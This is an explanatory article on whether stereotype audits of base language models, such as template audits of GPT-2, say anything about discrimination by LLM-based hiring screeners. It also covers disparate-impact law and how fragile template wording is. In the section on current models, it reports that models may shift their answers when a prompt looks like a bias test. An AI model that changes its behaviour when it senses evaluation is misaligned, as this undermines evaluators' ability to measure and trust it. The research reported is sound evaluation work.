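# Bias audits of base language models as evidence about hiring tools

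## What is a hiring tool built on a language model, and when does it discriminate?

Employers use hiring tools, software that sorts, scores or ranks job applicants, to reduce applications to a number that a recruiter can read. Many of these tools now run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it is hard to say how many. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank candidates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, cite an estimate that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, but this includes uses other than screening.

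Researchers test language models for stereotypes by having them finish short sentences such as "The Black woman works as a ...". People often cite the results as a warning about hiring software. Many steps separate a completed sentence from a rejected applicant, and whether the warning applies to a particular employer's tool depends on those steps.

### From base model to hiring tool

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developer runs a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common in its training text. It also learns whatever associations between groups and jobs appear in the training text.

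The developer then trains the model further to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers, and preference learning, in which the developer adjusts the model towards answers that raters preferred. Developers also use post-training to discourage unwanted output, including stereotypes. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the version that most employers and vendors use.

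A vendor or an employer can turn a language model into a hiring tool in two ways. The simpler way is to write a prompt that combines a standing instruction with the job posting and the résumé. The other is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the vendor's or employer's own data, such as past applications. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bias in Language Models* that fine-tuning has become less common, and that people often use models as they come, with an instruction ahead of the user's text or a few worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call the general model "upstream" and the system built from it "downstream". The employer that uses the tool is the deployer, whether it built the tool or bought it.

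### Four common designs

Some tools match résumés to jobs by embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool computes one embedding for the job description and one for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close they lie to the job. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a job *j* and a résumé *r*,

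cos(*j*, *r*) = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| |*r*|),

which is 1 when the two lists, drawn as arrows, point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Wilson and Caliskan simulated a tool of this kind with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and three embedding models, and counted the closest 10% of résumés for each job as selected. The model writes nothing at any point, so there is no sentence in which a stereotype could show.

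Other tools score one applicant at a time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does this with a single prompt. The system message gives the model the role of an HR hiring manager, the user message contains a job posting and one candidate's profile, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. The researchers tested fourteen models from eight providers. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero so that each model always gave its most probable answer. A deployer can also ask for a grade from 1 to 5 or a score from 0 to 100, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests both formats alongside a shortlist-or-reject decision.

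A tool can also compare applicants by putting two or more résumés in one prompt and asking the model to pick the best one or rank them. An applicant's result then depends on who else is in the prompt and on the order of the résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. The study also compared rankings of four candidates across all 24 possible orders, and again the same qualifications could lead to different results. These order effects are separate from race and sex, but an auditor who always puts the white-sounding name first could easily mistake one for an effect of race.

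The fourth design is a fine-tuned classifier, a general model that a vendor or employer has trained further on past applications with known outcomes so that it outputs a label such as "advance" or "reject". It learns what counts as a good applicant largely from those outcomes. If the recruiters who decided them favoured men, the classifier can learn to favour men even if the general model did not.

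*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes that individual recruiters also use language models for ad-hoc decisions. A recruiter who pastes two CVs into a chatbot has in effect made a hiring tool that no vendor has tested and nobody else knows about.

### Stereotypes and decisions

If a model completes "The woman works as a" with "nurse" and "The man works as a" with "surgeon", that is a representational harm, meaning that the text depicts a group in a limiting or demeaning way, whether or not anyone loses anything by it. An allocative harm is an unequal distribution of something people want or need. Lum and colleagues give jobs and financial resources as examples. Interviews are another, so a rejected applicant's complaint is about an allocative harm.

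Either harm can occur without the other. A model that writes stereotyped bedtime stories might still give matched résumés the same score, and a tool that outputs only a number can give women lower numbers without writing anything about them. Wilson and Caliskan's simulation included 27 tests for gender, one for each pairing of a model with an occupation. The tool selected men's names more often in 51.9% of the tests, women's names more often in 11.1%, and both at equal rates in the remaining 37%.

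These gaps did not necessarily follow the existing make-up of the workforce in each occupation, which makes it harder to predict decisions from stereotypes about jobs. If the models had simply been matching men to male-dominated jobs and women to female-dominated ones, the gaps should have followed the workforce fairly closely.

### When unequal selection counts as discrimination

The main federal law against employment discrimination in the United States is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it, and the agency's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how it applies to selection software. The EEOC took its AI guidance down in January 2025, when President Trump took office, but Wilson and Caliskan point out that the anti-discrimination laws did not change.

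Title VII recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats some people less favourably because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no intent. According to the EEOC, it occurs when an employer uses a neutral test or procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the test or procedure is related to the job and meets a "business necessity". The plaintiff has to show that a particular procedure causes the disparity, and the employer then has to prove the justification (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

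**Example – a gap in employment**

An employer instructs its tool to reject women. That is disparate treatment.

A second employer instructs its tool to deduct points for any gap in employment of more than a year. The instruction does not mention sex. But if women who apply are more likely than men to have such gaps, the tool will reject a larger share of the women, and the employer may have to show that the deduction is related to the job.

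Removing names from the résumés would not help the second employer. It may not help much in general, since location, word choice and education can signal who an applicant is. Wilson and Caliskan mention an Amazon recruiting tool, known since 2018, that discriminated against graduates of all-women's colleges.

A model that gives a lower score because a name sounds Black is harder to classify. The employer may not have intended to discriminate, but a procedure that responds to a sign of race is hardly neutral. There is some evidence that models respond to such signs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, which used data from a large European freelance marketplace, found that a model's scores varied with perceived gender and ethnicity, and suggests that the model was using them as clues to competence.

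Disparate impact is usually a matter of counting. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group).

Say 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men and 30 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The tool would have had to advance 40 women to reach 0.8.

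The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, and it works poorly for small numbers. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool advances five men and three women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A low ratio also does not settle the case, because the employer can still try to justify the procedure.

Federal agencies are now dropping the four-fifths rule, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional on June 9, 2026, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its own regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final action to rescind them in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate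 Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. Some legal scholars, including Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarizes their reply. Rescission does not repeal Title VII, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review. The ratio behind the rule is also used outside the guidelines, for instance in New York City's audit law.

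### Why people reason from the model to the tool

A template audit fills a fixed sentence with different group terms or names and compares the model's completions, as Kirk and colleagues did with GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. The result is usually a stereotype score, which measures how strongly the model links groups with traits or jobs. A correspondence audit submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the decisions. Economists have long used this method on human recruiters, and Wilson and Caliskan used a similar one on their three models, putting 80 different names on the same résumés.

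The best evidence about an employer's tool would be a correspondence audit of that tool, together with the selection rates of its actual applicants. Outsiders can seldom get either. The tools are often proprietary, and Wilson and Caliskan cite a study of developers' public statements in which many claimed to reduce bias but gave little evidence of how. Employers hold the applicant data and have reasons not to share it. The National Law Review article advises them to analyse their workforce data under attorney-client privilege, because a candid self-assessment could otherwise be disclosed in a lawsuit.

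An open model, on the other hand, is there for anyone to download, and a template audit of it needs no applicants, no résumés and no employer's permission. There is also a respectable argument for starting there. Proprietary systems use language models too, so a simulation with open ones "could approximate their effect on proprietary systems", as Wilson and Caliskan put it. A good deal hangs on "could", even for their study, which at least gave the models a hiring task. A template audit of a base model starts much further back. To get from its result to the claim that a certain employer's tool discriminates, one has to assume all of the following:

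1. The score is stable. If "works as a" becomes "has a job as a", the model still links the same groups with the same jobs.
2. The association survives post-training, and is still there in the assistant that the developer releases.
3. It survives the deployer's prompt or fine-tuning. A model that completes a bare sentence with a stereotype may behave differently with two pages of work history and a list of requirements in front of it.
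4. It holds for the subgroup in question. A score for women and a score for Black people do not add up to a score for Black women.
5. It changes who is selected. Losing two points out of 100 makes no difference to an applicant with 85 when the cut-off is 60. It makes all the difference to one with 61.

When a model's associations carry over into the behaviour of a system built from it, researchers call this bias transfer. The whole argument depends on five assumptions, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true, given that those before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, and the real chances surely differ from tool to tool.

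A false assumption means only that the template audit is no evidence against the tool. A classifier that learned from biased decisions may still discriminate, even if the base model's stereotype score was zero.

The list also changes with the tool's design. If a vendor fine-tunes a classifier directly from a base model, the association doesn't have to survive post-training. An embedding model is trained differently, to place similar texts close together, and the association would have to survive that training. For the recruiter with two CVs and a chatbot, whether the chatbot discriminates depends almost entirely on what the developer's post-training did.

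## How does a template audit work, and what has it found?

In a template audit, the auditor has the model finish each version of the sentence many times and counts the different completions. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2 on a large scale and drew a conclusion about hiring from the results.

### From a sentence to a job title

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the templates in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. They had GPT-2 continue phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", then rated how each continuation made the group look, a measure they called "regard". Ordinary sentiment software measured this less well, especially for the job phrases. Two such programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. After the job phrases, GPT-2 wrote more negative things about Black people, women and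 gay people than about white people, men and straight people. After the phrases about reputation, it wrote more negative things about men than about women.

Kirk and colleagues counted jobs instead of using ratings. Their main template was "The [X][Y] works as a ...", where Y is "man" or "woman" and X is an ethnicity, a religion, a sexuality, a political affiliation or blank. GPT-2 completed each of the 28 resulting versions 7,000 times. A second template, "[Name] works as a ...", used 200 popular first names, 20 for each sex in each of five world regions, with 1,000 completions per name. The two templates produced 396,000 completions in total.

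The researchers chose the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In May 2021 it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They kept the default settings to see what a non-expert would get.

The researchers then used a program to extract job titles from the sentences. They excluded sentences in which it found none, such as "The man works as a volunteer", which made up 10.6% of the group sentences and 19.6% of the name sentences. They also removed 2,000 sentences in which the program had mistaken the African first name Princess for an occupation. They merged "nurse practitioner" with "nurse" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" separate.

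Finally, they removed every job that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of a category's completions. The plain "man" and "woman" prompts had 14,000 completions between them, so a job needed at least 35 mentions to be kept. About 80% of the sample remained. An employer hiring for an unusual job will probably not find it in the results.

### The regressions

For each remaining job, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors at once. They did this separately for ethnicity (55 jobs), religion (64), sexuality (72) and politics (71), which makes 262 regressions. They fitted none for the names, because there was no natural reference group. Each regression has the form

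log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ · Woman + Σ γ_c · Category_c + Σ δ_c · (Category_c × Woman),

where *p* is the probability that GPT-2 names the job. "Woman" is 1 if the prompt says "woman" and 0 if it says "man". "Category_c" is 1 if the prompt names group *c*, such as "Black", and 0 otherwise. With everything at 0, only β₀ is left, which describes the plain prompt "The man works as a ...".

The last term is the interaction. It measures whether "Black woman" changes the odds by more or less than "Black" and "woman" would together. The numbers below are invented, for the job "cleaner":

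| Prompt | Terms that apply | Odds of "cleaner" |
|---|---|---|
| The man | β₀ | 1 to 100 |
| The woman | β₀ + β₁ | 4 to 100 |
| The Black man | β₀ + γ | 2 to 100 |
| The Black woman, no interaction | β₀ + β₁ + γ | 8 to 100 |
| The Black woman, δ = 0.69 | β₀ + β₁ + γ + δ | 16 to 100 |

Adding on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the odds. "Woman" multiplies them by four and "Black" by two, so without an interaction the odds for a Black woman are eight times those for the plain "man". An interaction of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles them again. Even with a zero interaction, Black women, in the fourth row, get "cleaner" more often than any of the groups above them.

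In the real data, the "woman" term was statistically significant in 71% of the ethnicity regressions, 61% of those for religion and for sexuality, and 59% of those for politics. The interactions were significant less often, in 26% to 31% of cases on average, depending on the category. Within ethnicity, the rate was 38% for Hispanic women, 36% for Black women and 16% for white women. These rates are well above the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold.

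Significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, though, because even a tiny difference becomes significant if the auditor generates enough completions. The pseudo-R² that Kirk and colleagues report is a better guide. It equals 1 − ln *L*_M / ln *L*₀, where *L*_M is the likelihood of the data under the fitted regression and *L*₀ is the likelihood under a regression with no predictors. Adding the "woman" term raised it by 3.2 to 3.5 percentage points, and adding the interactions raised it by about another 0.4. The "woman" term clearly improved the fit far more than the interactions did, though both increases are small in absolute terms because GPT-2 chooses words partly at random, which no regression can predict.

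### Fewer jobs for women

Eight jobs made up half of the completions for the plain "woman" prompt, compared with 16 for the plain "man" prompt. Covering 90% of completions took 43 jobs for women and 66 for men.

The five most common jobs for women were waitress (14%), nurse (11%), maid, receptionist and teacher, which together made up 41% of the completions for women. The top five for men were security guard (8%), manager, waiter, janitor and mechanic, which made up 24%. More than 90% of the software engineers were men. The researchers found only three jobs that GPT-2 gave to men and women about equally often: writer, reporter and sales representative. They repeated the test on XLNet, another popular model of the time, and found a similar imbalance, with 6 jobs covering half of the completions for women and 9 covering half for men.

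### Comparison with the real workforce

Some of GPT-2's output resembles the American labour market. To measure how much, Kirk and colleagues matched 44 of the 50 jobs GPT-2 named most often to occupations in 2019 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

The two sets of numbers were not directly comparable. The audit had used the same number of prompts for each of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, so each made up 12.5% of an artificial population. In the real workforce there are many more white women than Asian women. The researchers therefore multiplied each group's predicted share of a job by

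γ(*c*) = *G*(*c*) · *E*(*c*) / 0.125,

where *G*(*c*) is the share of workers who have the group's gender and *E*(*c*) the share who have its ethnicity. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the regression.) For white women the factor is 0.47 × 0.777 / 0.125 = 2.92, and for Black women it is 0.47 × 0.123 / 0.125 = 0.46. The calculation assumes that women make up the same share of every ethnic group's workers, because the researchers had no figures that crossed the two.

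After rescaling, GPT-2's predictions were close to the real figures for both gender and ethnicity. The match for ethnicity is less impressive than it sounds. If GPT-2 had ignored ethnicity and given all ethnic groups the same jobs, the rescaling alone would have set each group's share of every job in line with its share of the workforce, which is a reasonable estimate for many jobs. But the rescaling factors for men and women overall are 1.06 and 0.94, which change the predictions very little, so any match for gender has to come from the completions themselves.

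For gender, GPT-2's ranking of jobs by their share of women matched the real one fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.628, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-2's output was less segregated than the real workforce. Its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average in jobs where women hold under a quarter of the positions, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they hold over three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may come from the training text, since people may be more inclined to write about a male nurse or a female plumber than about the usual case.

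This is consistent with the finding that GPT-2 concentrates women in a few jobs, because that finding is about the share of nurses among women, P(nurse | woman), rather than the share of women among nurses, P(woman | nurse). GPT-2 assigned 11% of women to nursing, when the real figure is about 4%, but men also made up too large a share of its nurses, so it produced too many nurses of both sexes.

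Whether GPT-2 is biased depends on the measure. It is heavily biased compared with an equal split of men and women in every job, but it leans slightly towards equality compared with the actual make-up of each job. In the range of jobs it gives women, it is more stereotyped than the real workforce. The top five jobs account for 41% of the women in its output, compared with 17% of real working women. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect the existing distribution or correct it.

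None of these benchmarks is enough to judge a hiring tool. The share of plumbers who are women doesn't show whether a particular applicant can do the job. That share may also partly reflect past discrimination, which Kirk and colleagues list among the reasons women cluster in certain jobs. A hiring tool that reproduced the current makeup of the workforce would help preserve it.

### From names to CV screening

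Kirk and colleagues also ran a test closer to hiring, using prompts that contained a first name instead of a group term. The differences between men and women shrank, and writer and consultant were the two most common jobs for both sexes in all five regions. The researchers called this "reassuring" because it suggested less harm from uses such as automated CV screening. They also noted as a downside that explicit group terms still produced blanket stereotypes.

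The test compared African names with European ones, which is not the same as comparing the names of Black and white Americans. The researchers took the names from lists of popular names by country and grouped them by region. This weakens the reasoning for using names, which is plausible at first sight because a CV nearly always has a name at the top and seldom says "Black woman".

Later models also respond more strongly to names. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when only a name indicated gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the job of engineer to 95.2% of the men. Three other models in the study assigned jobs less unevenly, with teacher and graphic designer among the top five for almost every group.

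A more basic problem would remain even with perfect names. A template audit estimates the probability of a job given a group:

P(job | group).

A screener does something else. It takes a résumé and a job as given and produces a judgement:

score(résumé, job, group).

A hiring tool discriminates if its score changes when the applicant's group changes but the résumé and the job stay the same. The template in a template audit contains no résumé, and the model supplies the job.

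**Example – two electricians**

Anna and Adam are both licensed electricians with eight years' experience. A model prompted to guess their jobs from their names alone outputs "electrician" far more often for Adam.

Anna and Adam then both apply for a post as an electrician. Their résumés state their occupations, which the model previously had to guess. If it was using their names only as a clue to their occupations, it now gives them the same score.

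A second model predicts "electrician" equally often for Anna and Adam. It could still rate Anna's eight years of experience lower than Adam's, and a template audit would not detect this.

*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, but evaluated the information in men's and women's cover letters equally.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, measured how likely the model was to continue "The {occupation} was a" with a word for a woman or a man. It reports the average logarithm of the female probability divided by the male one, which was −1.11. With "The competent {occupation} was a", the average fell to −2.14. If these are natural logarithms, a female word was typically about a third as likely as a male one in the first case and about an eighth as likely in the second.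 The occupations were the same, so the difference came from the word "competent". With "incompetent", the figure was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective. An audit that tested only which jobs the model associates with men or women would have missed this effect, and competence is much closer than occupation to what a screener judges.

Studies that ask the model to judge something tend to find more mixed results. *FAIRE* (2025) changed the names on résumés and compared the scores with the originals'. With men's names, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.06 for human resources and rose by 0.16 for business development. When GPT-4o ranked candidates instead, it favoured women. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that in base models, mentioning a relevant occupation always raised the expertise score significantly, while demographic terms generally changed it far less. Screening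 models also respond to details that no template contains. In *Can AI Judge You?*, some required qualifications changed the score more than others in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model.

Kirk and colleagues' reassurance therefore doesn't follow from their result. For the same reason, a model completing "The woman works as a" with "waitress" doesn't show that a hiring tool built on it must discriminate. Wilson and Caliskan's résumé-matching results suggest that names can still do harm in screening.

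Completions are much better evidence about software that suggests jobs to people than about other employment software, because the user receives something very like P(job | group). *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) examined the job recommendations of later models. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) did so with five models from the Llama family, varying the person's pronouns and country of origin. If such a service steers a woman towards waitressing, she may never apply for other jobs, in which case no screener for those jobs will see her résumé.

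### What audits of later models report

The GPT-2 figures describe a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards and that an employer is very unlikely to use for screening. Researchers now use it mainly for comparison. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) compared a larger version of GPT-2 with the newer Apertus models. They collected hundreds of completions for sentences such as "She decided to work as", because a biased continuation may be one of the less likely ones, which a single run can easily miss.

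Many later audits reverse the template, naming a job and counting how many men and women the model writes about. They have not confirmed that models show less gender segregation between jobs than the workforce does. Kotek and Dockum (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four models and found them three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that matched the stereotype for a person's gender, a larger skew than official job statistics would justify.

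Two audits of base models from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI, found gender skews in opposite directions. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. In a sample of that text, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model followed the same pattern and represented women slightly less often than the text did. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the base version of OLMo 3 and found a higher share of women than in the real workforce for nearly all of 84 occupations.

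It is hard to say how much of this is a change in the models, because the two studies used different methods. Thaler and colleagues used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and counted gendered words. Gadhia and colleagues had the model continue a first-person description of a worker, then had a second model infer the worker's gender.

The ranking of jobs by how often their characters are women has changed much less than the overall number of women. Across the base version of OLMo 3 and its three post-trained versions, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist. For a carpenter, they were less than a hundredth of the odds for an artist. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar surplus of women in stories about 106 occupations. Women were over 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were over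 80% in only 5.

Another large audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), tested assistants rather than base models. It had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. The models tended to assign one gender per occupation. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every worker the same gender.

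The gender a model assigned most often in an occupation was usually the majority gender in the real workforce, but in 27 of 164 model-occupation pairs it was the other one. Women hold 23% of chefs' jobs in the United States, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, while the real figure is 20%.

The pattern for race was different. Averaged over models and occupations, Black workers were underrepresented by 9 percentage points and white workers by 31, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. In Gemini's output, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic. An auditor who looked only at gender would have concluded that these models lean towards women in skilled jobs, and missed that Black workers were almost absent from many occupations.

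Audits closer to the original design still find stereotypes in base models. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) gave nine models sentences that already stated the person's job, such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are". "Mother" was among the five words most characteristic of the completions about women in all four base models that they also tested in an instruction-tuned version. This association is a stereotype, but it is not a judgement of how well the woman does the job.

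Names also affect the answers of more recent models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Forcing a choice will bring out even a slight preference, and the results depended heavily on the sentence.

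## How far does the result depend on the wording of the template?

An auditor who writes a template makes many small choices. Kirk and colleagues could have written "is employed as a" instead of "works as a", or "lady" instead of "woman". They could also have picked different names, sampling settings or a different cut-off for rare jobs. If these choices change the score a lot, the score is weak evidence even about the model the auditor tested, let alone about a hiring tool.

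### Changing one word

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of earlier audits while keeping their meaning. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, or swapped in synonyms. A small group of specialists voted on which rewordings to keep. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text.

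One of the templates was "X is Y", where X is a word for a man or a woman and Y is a positive or negative trait. For each trait, the researchers measured whether RoBERTa linked it more with men or with women, after correcting for how often the model predicts each word anyway. The table gives the share of traits that RoBERTa linked more with men, so 50% would mean no overall lean.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
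|---|---|---|
| X is Y (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| X was Y | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| X can be described as Y | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The model linked nearly four fifths of the traits with women when the template used "is", but at least two thirds of them with men when it used "was". An auditor's choice of tense would therefore have reversed the reported bias.

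The two columns move together, though, and are never more than five points apart. The wording seems to have changed how likely RoBERTa was to put a man in the sentence, but to have had much less effect on whether men or women got the better traits, which should matter more to an applicant.

The results for sentiment were less dramatic. The researchers trained RoBERTa further to rate sentences as positive or negative, then compared its ratings of the same sentence about a man and about a woman. They started with seven templates, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", and wrote 40 rewordings. Thirteen of the 40 led to a different conclusion from the original: nine lost a statistically significant lean towards men, three gained one and one reversed it. But 28 of the 40 still showed a significant lean towards men, so an auditor who used all of them would have got the direction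 right.

### Changing the list of occupations

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made small changes to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test sentences for comparing models. One, BiasNLI, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", and tests whether it infers the second from the first. The first neither implies the second nor rules it out, so the score is the share of about two million such pairs that the model labels neutral.

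The researchers drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the benchmark's occupations, and scored five models on every sample. Three of the models' scores overlapped so much that their order often depended on which occupations were in the sample. Negating the verbs ("did not buy") moved one model's score by 28 points and changed its rank. Seshadri and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, found that switching from active to passive voice reversed the sign of the gap between male and female words.

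In one sentence from the other benchmark, Winogender, an engineer tells a client that "he" has to pay on time from now on, and the model must work out who "he" is. Picking the engineer for "he" and the client for "she" counts as bias. On the original sentences, the model SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA. When the researchers added a clause after the client, such as "who just returned from the beach", SpanBERT looked more biased.

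Selvam and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a model might tend to link "she" to the nearest noun, whatever it is. The benchmark would record this tendency as a stereotype about engineers, and the extra clause would change how often it appeared.

### Templates and benchmarks that disagree

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem with templates that mean almost nothing, such as "This is the ...". Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether such templates give consistent results. They scored random sets of ten professions with each template, reasoning that two good templates should produce higher bias scores for the same sets. Many of the correlations were very weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

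Part of the disagreement between templates came from the scoring. The researchers first used the model's internal representation of the whole sentence, and the templates agreed better when they switched to the representation of only the word in the blank. The researchers also compared several published bias metrics across five models, with mixed results, and advised practitioners to test the downstream task as well. Five models are too few to draw strong conclusions about any one pair of metrics.

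Ready-made benchmarks also have problems. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowd-written items contrast a stereotype with an altered version. Some of the supposed stereotypes are not stereotypes, and some alterations change more than the group. Seshadri and colleagues describe the main finding as a lack of clarity about what the benchmarks measure. A later survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), adds that StereoSet covers some categories far more heavily than others. A model that improves on the heavily covered categories can look fairer overall while its behaviour towards the other groups stays the same.

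### Turning text into a number

The sampling settings matter too, because they determine how a model's probabilities become words. Suppose a model can continue a sentence only with "nurse", at 60%, or "doctor", at 40%. The temperature *T* changes the odds between them to

odds at temperature *T* = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/*T*).

At a temperature of 1, the model writes "nurse" 60% of the time. At 0.5, the odds of "nurse" rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of 69%, and at zero the model always writes "nurse". If rewording the template lowers the probability at temperature 1 from 60% to 49%, an auditor who reads the probabilities sees a drop of 11 percentage points, while one who counts the words the model writes at temperature zero sees "nurse" fall from 100% to 0%.

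Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found this kind of exaggeration in six open instruction-tuned models. Scores that counted the pronouns a model produced changed more with the prompt than scores based on its probabilities. The probabilities are better for studying the model, but users see only its output, which the counts measure.

When an auditor makes the model choose between two options, their order also matters. In Bhetwal and colleagues' test with pairs of first names, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. Moving a male name from one position to the other changed the odds by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.2. The researchers randomised the order, and could hardly have seen the effect of gender otherwise.

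Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree with whatever statement they get, including both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

### Do current models have the same problem?

The models in the 2021 and 2022 studies are small and old, and one might expect newer ones to cope better with a change of tense. Gao and Kreiss's results are not encouraging. They gave models a physical attribute, such as long hair, and compared prompts like "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear ..." with "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind when I hear ...". They measured the change as

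½ · Σ |*P*₁(*g*) − *P*₂(*g*)|,

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of each pronoun *g* ("he", "she" or "they") under the two prompts. It is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. For most of the models it averaged about 0.5.

When a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss think the models may have learned in training what a good answer to such a test looks like, which doesn't require them to be aware of being tested. Some of the shift is less worrying because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word. But when Gao and Kreiss made small changes to the prompts of two published benchmarks, the measured bias shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

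*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests a change that matters more for hiring. The researchers asked ten open models, with 14 to 120 billion parameters, about either one group or two groups at a time. In their toy example, the one-group question is "Should the school hire Mary?" and the two-group question is whether it should hire Mary or James. The score, from −1 to 1, is how much more often the model favours one group than the other.

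In one benchmark, where the model decides who gets something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0 when it considered men and women separately. When it had to choose between them, it scored 0.77 in favour of women, meaning it chose the woman nearly nine times in ten. That score fell to 0.24 when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before answering. On another benchmark, BBQ, the same model leaned towards stereotypical answers. An auditor could therefore use one of these results to report that Llama is neutral, another to report that it favours women, and another to report that it stereotypes them.

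The difference between the two kinds of question disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer them. A template like "The woman works as a ..." contains no such information, so it is among the cases where the form of the question matters most.

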